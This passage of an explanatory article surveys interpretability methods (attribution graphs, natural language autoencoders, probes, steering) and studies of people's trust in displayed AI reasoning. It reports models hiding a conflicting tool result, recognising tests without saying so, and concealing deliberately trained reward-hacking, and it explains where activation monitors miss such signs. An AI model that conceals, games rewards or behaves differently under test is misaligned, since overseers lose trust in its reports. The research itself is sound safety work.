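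The researchers tested this by changing the user's suggested answer. The model's reasoning on the cosine problem then ended at whatever number they suggested, but on the square root problem it still gave 8 as the root of 64. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8.

In an ordinary hint test, a researcher can tell that a hint changed the answer but not how. Here the graph shows that the hint affected the answer through one invented intermediate value. It doesn't show why the model used the user's number. That probably depends on attention, and the method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

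The researchers say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. The researchers already had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problems before they looked. A graph that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the written reasoning is accurate.

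The method is also slow. Each graph explains a single output token, and a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand it. At that rate, a 5,000-token trace would take at least 5,000 hours, so researchers have to pick the few tokens that matter, such as the digit where a calculation first goes wrong.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces text that people can read without this training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two altered copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.

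Training reduces the rebuilding error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V(h)

Here h is the original list, V the verbalizer, z its text and R the reconstructor. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a smaller error.

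The researchers report how well this works as a share of the variation explained:

share explained = 1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of all the lists. Someone who always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30 percent of the error from guessing the average.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the scores improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also penalised the verbalizer during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from its starting point. Later they checked for a code by rewording the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them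 into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The best evidence that the explanations can be right comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The decoded text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They began to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched for such examples and found them. The verbalizer couldn't have invented those examples, so they are stronger support than another reading of the same activations would be.

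In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, so the user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. The decoded text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem.

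### Signs that a model recognised a test

Anthropic has used the method to look for cases where a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and decoded the activations at each one into an explanation. They then used a language model to classify whether each explanation referred to a test, and counted the response if at least one did. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97 percent of them.

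Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being tested on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16 percent, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In real conversations with Claude, it was below 1 percent.

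Counting a response when just one explanation mentions a test could make a small error rate look large. If one explanation in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 22 percent of responses would count. The low figure for real conversations implies fewer than about one mistake in 5,000 explanations, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole result. But chats differ from coding problems in many ways, so a closer comparison is the 50 sessions in which Anthropic's own staff used Claude for programming. Two of these counted, and both were conversations about designing tests.

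Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use, and they also added or subtracted activations associated with being tested while the model worked on six tests. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

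These checks support the claim that the activations held information about a test that was missing from the text. They are less convincing about how the model interpreted or used that information. One explanation that counted as awareness described the activations as "Consistent with swebench task format". A programmer may recognise a textbook exercise without thinking about being examined, and the model's recognition may have had no effect on its code.

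The 26 percent also isn't the model's estimate of the chance that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another.

Decoding activations can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test involving Kyle, the written text mentioned a test more often than the decoded activations did. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response with several thousand, and the sentence voicing suspicion may take up only twenty or thirty. Decoding even the tokens next to such a sentence revealed no awareness. The absence of any mention of a test in the decoded text is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware of one, and the same is true of the reasoning trace.

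### False statements, layers and cost

The explanations contain many false statements. One explanation falsely described the text before a poem as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Another, about a passage on Korean history, named a historical work that the passage never mentioned. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and that statements recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They also deleted single statements from an explanation and measured how much worse the rebuilt list became. Deleting true statements had a larger effect on average, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a particular statement was true.

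All of this concerns statements about the input, which anyone can check against the original text. A statement like "the model plans to mislead the grader" can't be checked that way, so a rule that works for statements about the input may not work for it.

The result also depends on which layer the researchers choose. One experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scores its answers, and to hide that it did so. The model therefore had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A decoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model found references to the flaws. A decoder for a layer two-thirds of the way up often mentioned the individual habits but never their shared motive.

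An AI agent investigating this model identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the decoder for the earlier layer, and in less than 3 percent without it. The agent had no access to the training data in either case. The decoder helped, but most investigations still failed, even though researchers had deliberately given the model a motive to find.

Each explanation runs to about 500 tokens, so decoding every token of a 5,000-token trace would produce about 2.5 million tokens of explanation for a single layer. The researchers consider it impractical to decode every token of a text much longer than 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Google, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

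### What a reading can't establish

A model may not use every fact that a method can read from its activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists this as a basic weakness of probes, which detect correlations rather than causes. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a maths question uses British or American spelling, even though the spelling would have no effect on the answer.

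The model with the hidden motive is a harder case. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in it that represents the flaws in its scoring program. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, so its activity doesn't show that the motive affected any particular answer. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The motive contributed to that answer, but the graph shows that other features contributed more, apparently because training had also given the model a simple habit of mentioning chocolate when the topic was food.

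A probe applied late in the trace, like Mendi and Bent's, can also pick up an answer the model has already written. If the model has just written "so the answer is B", attention can copy that B into the activations at the next token. A probe there will find B with great accuracy but reveal nothing that isn't already in the text. Text decoded from the activations has the same problem, because it sometimes quotes the context word for word.

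A researcher can deal with this by taking the reading before the answer first appears in the text, and by comparing the probe with a text-only classifier, as Mendi and Bent did.

A language model also writes the decoded text, so many of the earlier questions about traces apply to it too. When Opus 4.6 reported 491 although the tool had returned 492, the decoded text mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive the user. That seems the better reading, but someone who saw only the word "deception" could easily have concluded that the model had planned to deceive.

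The verbalizer's output might also contain its own inferences rather than the original model's. Different texts normally produce different activations, so a capable enough decoder could in principle recover much of the context from them and reach conclusions the original model didn't. For example, it might identify a task as a coding test when the original model had treated it as ordinary work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't exclude this. A linear probe is much less able to add content of its own because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

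### Steering as a test of cause

To find out whether something in the activations affects behaviour, researchers can change it and see what the model does. This is called steering. A common version adds a chosen direction to the activations at one token:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ (d / ‖d‖)

Here h is the original list, d is the direction, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the added list has half the magnitude of the original. In the tool-call experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, d was the difference between two sets of average activations.

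Fraser-Taliente and colleagues computed the vector d by editing decoded text. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The text decoded from the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which the model would normally use as its rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", turned both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference between them, d, at that one token. The model then ended its line with "a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other results were odd.

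The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the decoded text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and used the edit to steer the model, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit contained no odd numbers, so it seems to have changed how the model responded to the rule. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public API.

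A successful intervention shows that a direction can change the output, but does not by itself show that it caused the original output. The added activations may be much stronger than anything the model produces on its own. In one experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, the model gave synonyms instead of opposites only after they raised the relevant features to several times their normal strength. Suppressing a feature that was already active comes closer to testing what it did in the original run. For the soup question, they suppressed the features for the scoring flaws, and the answer changed from "Chocolate" to "vegetables". The original answer therefore depended on the motive, even though most of the support for chocolate came from other sources.

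An intervention may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong place. In the couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of rhyme changed when the researchers intervened at the line break, but not when they intervened at other tokens. An intervention may also fail because the model has a second route to the same answer, like the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

A hint test is easier than steering when the influence is in the prompt, as with the Stanford professor's note. Steering is most useful for influences that nobody can delete from the prompt, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

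### Who can do this while the text appears

All these methods require the model's activations, so only someone who runs it can use them. People who only read Claude's, GPT's or Gemini's reasoning in an app don't have this access.

With an open-weight model, a reader could watch a linear probe's estimate change as each word appears, because the probe adds negligible computation. A probe for four answer options on DeepSeek-R1 needs 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 multiplications per token, while R1 itself uses 37 billion weights for the same token. A natural language autoencoder needs far more computation, so it is better suited to a few chosen places in a finished trace.

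Some newer methods for reading open models without a fixed list of answers need less computation. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*) uses one fixed calculation per layer to list the concepts a model represents there. Its code is public, and the open model Qwen3.6-27B has an online demonstration. The developers ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's own neurons, which need no extra training, to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Some neurons may therefore be easier to interpret than the developers of attribution graphs assumed.

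Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of models, offers natural language autoencoders for several open models and links to the code for training new ones. As with the editing tests, results from an open model may not hold for a closed product.

Providers can run such checks on their own models. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The API doesn't return their readings under any display setting.

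The same update describes the team's retreat from its original aim of explaining neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey also attributes the change to Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. Monitors that see only the text may therefore catch less.

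Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Both teams now put more effort into partial readings that answer a practical question, such as whether a model is hiding a shortcut, than into a full account of how the model reached its answer.

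## Correct for the tendency to trust displayed reasoning

Most people who read a model's reasoning can't compare it with the model's activations, so they have to judge the text itself. Levy and colleagues found that people can hardly tell by reading which sentences mattered. Readers also use the text to decide whether to accept the answer. Researchers have run a series of experiments to test whether it helps them decide well or just makes them more trusting.

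False trust is accepting a wrong answer because of the reasoning shown with it. More trust isn't a mistake in itself, because the answer may be right. To measure false trust, an experiment needs some wrong answers and a comparison group that sees the same answers without any reasoning. Many studies lack one or the other and measure something related, such as ratings of trust or whether people notice a planted error.

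### Accepting right and wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had studied the subjects, but few could have solved the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

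One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw R1's raw trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
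| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 |
| Raw trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, traces and after-the-fact arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The results support this only for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. People who saw the raw trace accepted far more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Summaries slightly raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

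The abstract also says that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the raw trace helped just as much, measured by the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The group shown two-sided arguments did accept wrong answers least often, at a rate 7 percentage points below the group that saw nothing. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

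The last column is the paper's own measure of false trust:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

For the raw trace, this is 54 / (75 + 54) = 41.9 percent. That is lower than the 47.3 percent for answers alone because people accepted more right answers, while accepting wrong ones just as often. So you can't tell from the formula alone whether reasoning misled anyone.

The best display also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 answers right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. They would judge about 59 of the 100 correctly with no reasoning, 66 with two-sided arguments and 72 with the raw trace. The raw trace persuades people to accept answers, which mostly helps when the model is usually right. Two-sided arguments might still be better if a single wrong answer could do serious harm.

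How participants felt about the traces is clearer evidence of a problem. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when they said it hadn't. But they judged 56 percent of answers correctly when they said the trace had helped, and 67 percent when they said it hadn't. Their sense of having followed the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

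Participants' ratings of helpfulness were also a poor guide to where the text came from. DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided argument to defend an answer R1 had already given, yet 83 percent of the time participants found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the raw trace.

### Errors that readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning to test whether people would notice them. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short social scenario and the model's step-by-step judgement of whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how much they agreed with the verdict,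 then whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error (%) | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two thirds of the contradictions and inventions, and their trust fell by about a point, so they don't trust reasoning blindly. But they missed most of the omissions, and people who overlooked an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning.

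Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that nobody had edited. When Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the reasoning of six models on similar scenarios, it found a missing step in roughly 56 to 68 percent of cases. Some of these gaps may be harmless because every reader will fill in the missing step, but a reader who checks only the written steps will overlook the others.

Trust and agreement with the verdict were strongly correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who agreed more were also somewhat less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mainly reflects whether people like the verdict. That is plausible for moral questions, where readers have their own opinions and can't look up the answer. However, the correlation would be the same if people agreed with the verdict because they trusted the system. The researchers also say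 they haven't shown that agreement makes people less attentive.

The researchers did control the wording, giving each participant a hedged version with words such as "might", a neutral version, or a confident version with words such as "definitely". Of those who read the hedged version, 50.4 percent reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for the neutral version and 40.5 percent for the confident one. Trust and agreement hardly changed.

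These three figures average 46 percent, well below the 58 percent average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so they seem to include the sound reasoning too. In that case, part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. But the paper reports that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that a confident tone did cause people to miss real errors.

Confidence had a different effect in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Each of 68 participants typed in six factual questions and read a model's answers and reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", some with an expression of doubt, and some with neither. Participants accepted 96 percent of the answers when the reasoning ended with certainty, 91 percent when it ended with neither, and 84 percent when it ended with doubt.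 Their trust ratings followed the same order.

Participants also accepted fewer answers when the reasoning was flawed, 86 percent compared with 94 percent. In the paper's example, rejecting the answer would have been a mistake, even though it looks like good judgement. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer given is no in both versions. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the right conclusion. If the other questions followed this pattern, people who rejected an answer because of bad reasoning were wrong to do so.

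Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it at once, another after a short delay, and a third only if they clicked a button. Acceptance rates were 89, 95 and 88 percent, and the differences weren't significant. But each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

A person often has information that the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use that information when they can see the model's reasoning. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each candidate. In the first 20 rounds, they saw ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either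 of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have the personality rating.

In each round, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned money for being right both times. A third saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The others watched a brief or a longer version of the model's reasoning appear word by word.

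| | No reasoning | Brief | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI's, without the extra rating (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Final decisions that matched the AI's, with the extra rating (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made participants follow the AI about 4 percentage points more often in the rounds where they had more information than the AI. This is good evidence of over-reliance, because they had already made their own decisions and knew what information the AI lacked. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference.

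However, "crowds out" is a strong term for this effect, since people who saw the longer reasoning still kept more than four fifths of the benefit of the extra rating. Part of the shortfall may also come from the first 20 rounds, when the AI was more accurate than people and following it more often slightly improved their decisions. A higher starting point leaves less to gain, even if people make equally good decisions later. The experiment also used an artificial hiring rule, and doctors or lawyers might give up their own judgement more or less readily.

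### Watching text appear

The hiring experiment streamed all its reasoning at 20 words per second, so it can't show whether the movement on the screen added to the effect. Research on other services suggests it might. In 2011, Buell and Norton described the labor illusion, people's tendency to value a service more when they can see it working, even if the result is the same.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, summarise those experiments. People using simulated travel and dating sites valued the service more if they watched a display of the search while they waited than if they got identical results immediately. The number of sites the service actually searched made no difference. When people could see the display, longer waits tended to lower their ratings.

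Chen, Zhu and Zheng then looked for something similar in chatbot answers. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a question was repeated, the site chose at random between generating a new answer and replaying a stored one to save money. A new answer typically took 4.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 0.3 seconds for a stored one.

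Clear votes were available for 265 texts shown both ways. The same texts won 57 percent of their votes when visitors watched them being written and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. When the texts appeared all at once, voters were also less likely to call them complete, more likely to call them superficial, and 7 points more likely to call them incorrect.

The comparison exaggerates the effect on someone reading a single answer, because the stored text usually appeared beside another answer that was still being written. When both answers were stored, each got fewer thumbs-up than a freshly written answer, but the drop was about half as large. Many of the questions were also short and common, such as what the capital of France is.

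Most importantly, visitors voted on answers, not reasoning. About 28 percent of the texts came with reasoning, which also appeared all at once in the replays, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answer.

If busy servers doubled the time an answer took, its chance of winning the vote rose by at most about 1.4 percentage points, and perhaps not at all. Visitors who waited longer were less likely to ask another question.

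A wait before the text starts may work differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that paused for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply. On a seven-point scale, they rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after the shortest wait and about 6.1 after the longer ones, but they didn't trust the replies more after a longer wait. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. In fact, the researchers' server was holding back replies from GPT-4o, a model that doesn't reason before it answers.

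*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) used the display most like a commercial product's. In the study, 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. One group got a reply with no sign of thinking. The others first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, with text that stressed either emotional support or expert knowledge. GPT-4o wrote this text and the advice from separate prompts, so the supposed thinking had no role in producing the advice.

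People who saw the supportive text rated the chatbot as warmer and more empathetic. Those who saw the expert text gave it 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 for the group that saw no thinking. Neither text significantly changed ratings of competence. In their comments, people often took the five seconds as a sign of effort. One wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Others were disappointed to get basic advice after such a build-up.

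Only the groups with a panel waited those five seconds, so the ratings could reflect the text, the delay or both. Together, these studies make it likely that live display affects how people judge an AI's output. They don't settle the matter for reasoning displays, because none of them compares the same reasoning text shown live and all at once with everything else unchanged.

### Why readers trust it

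Perceived effort is a natural explanation for the results on waiting and streaming, and participants suggested it themselves, but the evidence for it is indirect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that text that appears at a readable pace may simply be easier to follow. The votes in their study can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both fit their finding that slower writing brought no added benefit.

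Another possible cause is fluency, or how easily people can read a text. Raw traces are not fluent. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 people rated four kinds of reasoning text, 25 people per kind. R1's raw traces scored about 3.5 out of 5 for being easy to understand, and summaries of them scored about 4.5. Readers also found the raw traces much more mentally demanding.

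In the false-trust study, people accepted 64.5 percent of all answers when they saw the raw trace and 58.5 percent when they saw the summary. If fluency were the main cause of trust, the summary should have had the higher rate. The result suggests that hard-to-read text can persuade people too, perhaps because some readers take a long trace they can't follow as a sign of competence. It doesn't rule fluency out, because the two studies used different questions and small groups.

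Two experiments directly tested the effect of confident tone by varying it and keeping the rest of the reasoning the same, with different results. In Park and colleagues' study, a confident tone made people report fewer errors but left trust unchanged, whereas in Sun and colleagues' study it raised trust and acceptance. The designs may explain the difference. Sun's participants saw certain and doubtful versions one after another, each with an explicit statement about the model's confidence, so the contrast was hard to miss. Park's participants saw only one version, with the confidence expressed through ordinary wording throughout the text.

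The evidence that humanlike phrases increase trust is the weakest. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati suggest that readers recognise the language of a person solving a problem and infer that the answer must be sound, but they didn't test this. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, some people said the supportive text made the chatbot seem "real" or "human", and the chatbot scored higher for warmth when it used that text. But only the expert text, which people tended to describe in more mechanical terms, significantly raised the score that included trust. None of these experiments tested the effect of adding or removing phrases like "hmm" and "wait".

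Readers' trust in the reasoning is closely linked to their agreement with the outcome, but it is not known which causes the other. Researchers could test this by giving people with known opinions the same reasoning with different verdicts. Until then, it is reasonable to be most careful with reasoning that reaches the conclusion one hoped for, because that is where readers reported the fewest errors.

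### When reasoning helps

People in the false-trust study judged answers more accurately with any kind of explanation than with none, and other results are similar. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. A model's step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most of the explanations led to the right answer, people could have improved just by following them, without checking anything.

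A larger study, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), found no such gain from summaries. In it, 559 people solved ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admissions tests. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw the full trace before the answer, and some saw a summary beside the answer. People with summaries did about as well as people who saw only the answer.

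Layout can affect how well people find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error, and participants had to say which step was wrong, if any.

| Format | Planted errors located (%) | Sound solutions wrongly flagged (%) | Named as favourite (%) |
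|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5 | 7.7 | 22 |
| Majority vote among several attempts | 73.2 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 26 |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5 | 20.8 | 22 |
| General template, then filled in | 52.2 | 17.4 | 14 |

Plain text did best on both measures, while the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst. People also thought the series of smaller problems was the best format for locating errors. They did locate most of the errors in that format, but they raised more false alarms than in any other.

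Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the percentages come from very few answers. The false alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 percent, for example, would match 2 cases in 26 and 5 in 24. The large differences in finding errors are more convincing, but they apply to short solutions with about four steps. Reading a raw trace of several thousand tokens is much harder.

### What the tested countermeasures achieved

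Showing arguments for and against an answer is the most directly tested correction. In the false-trust study, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54 to 47 percent and raised acceptance of right ones from 60 to 68 percent. The groups were small, but no other display improved both rates by more than 5 points. It is also easy to try, because any chatbot can argue against its own answer.

Shortening the reasoning barely changed how often people followed the AI in the hiring experiment. Hiding the reasoning behind a button made no significant difference in Sun and colleagues' study.

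Everyone in the hiring experiment made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, as many people advise, and reasoning still made them follow the AI more often. Deciding first may have reduced the effect, but no group skipped that step, so there was nothing to compare against. Telling people what the AI didn't know wasn't enough either. When people got the extra rating and knew the AI lacked it, their agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points without reasoning but by only about 9 points with it.

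Expressions of doubt make readers more cautious, but they can help readers find mistakes only if the model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. Sun and colleagues added them equally often to sound and flawed reasoning, and readers' acceptance fell by 7 points overall. In Park and colleagues' study, hedged wording raised error reports by 3 points over neutral wording, which could be chance. Removing confident words seems to matter more than adding hedges.

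Earlier work gives some support to citing sources. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources, which give readers something to check outside the model's own text, reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did visible inconsistencies in the explanation.

Deliberate delays have had mixed results. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a well-explained pause helped people tell good advice from bad and rely less on AI. But in their own experiment, a longer wait made the replies seem more thoughtful, and only five people said they had used the time productively, for instance to plan their next question. A pause is therefore more likely to help if it comes with a task, such as writing down one's own answer.

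A second model can look for omissions that people miss, but how many it catches depends on the prompt. In Park and colleagues' tests, models given a general request to find errors caught 31 percent of missing steps. When the prompt described the possible kinds of error, they caught 79 percent, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20 percent. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps caught 90 percent but also flagged half of the sound reasoning. The tests covered only the models, so they don't show whether readers would make better decisions if they saw the warnings.

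### Advice that still needs testing

Researchers have proposed other measures but haven't tried them. Park and colleagues suggest examining the reasoning more closely when the user and the model disagree. Readers are already most alert in those cases, so this might do little to help them catch wrong answers they like. Sun and colleagues recommend short steps tied to evidence, with more detail on request. Chen, Gao and Liang want users to be able to interrupt the reasoning and ask whether the model has considered something they know.

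The results so far suggest a few things readers can try, though nobody has tested them together. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable. Before reading the reasoning, they could write down their own guess and any facts the chatbot doesn't have, such as an email in which the other side agreed to drop the clause. They could then look for any unstated step the conclusion depends on, and have the chatbot argue the opposite case. If the argument leaves out the email, their question is still unanswered, however long the argument took to appear and however certain it sounds.
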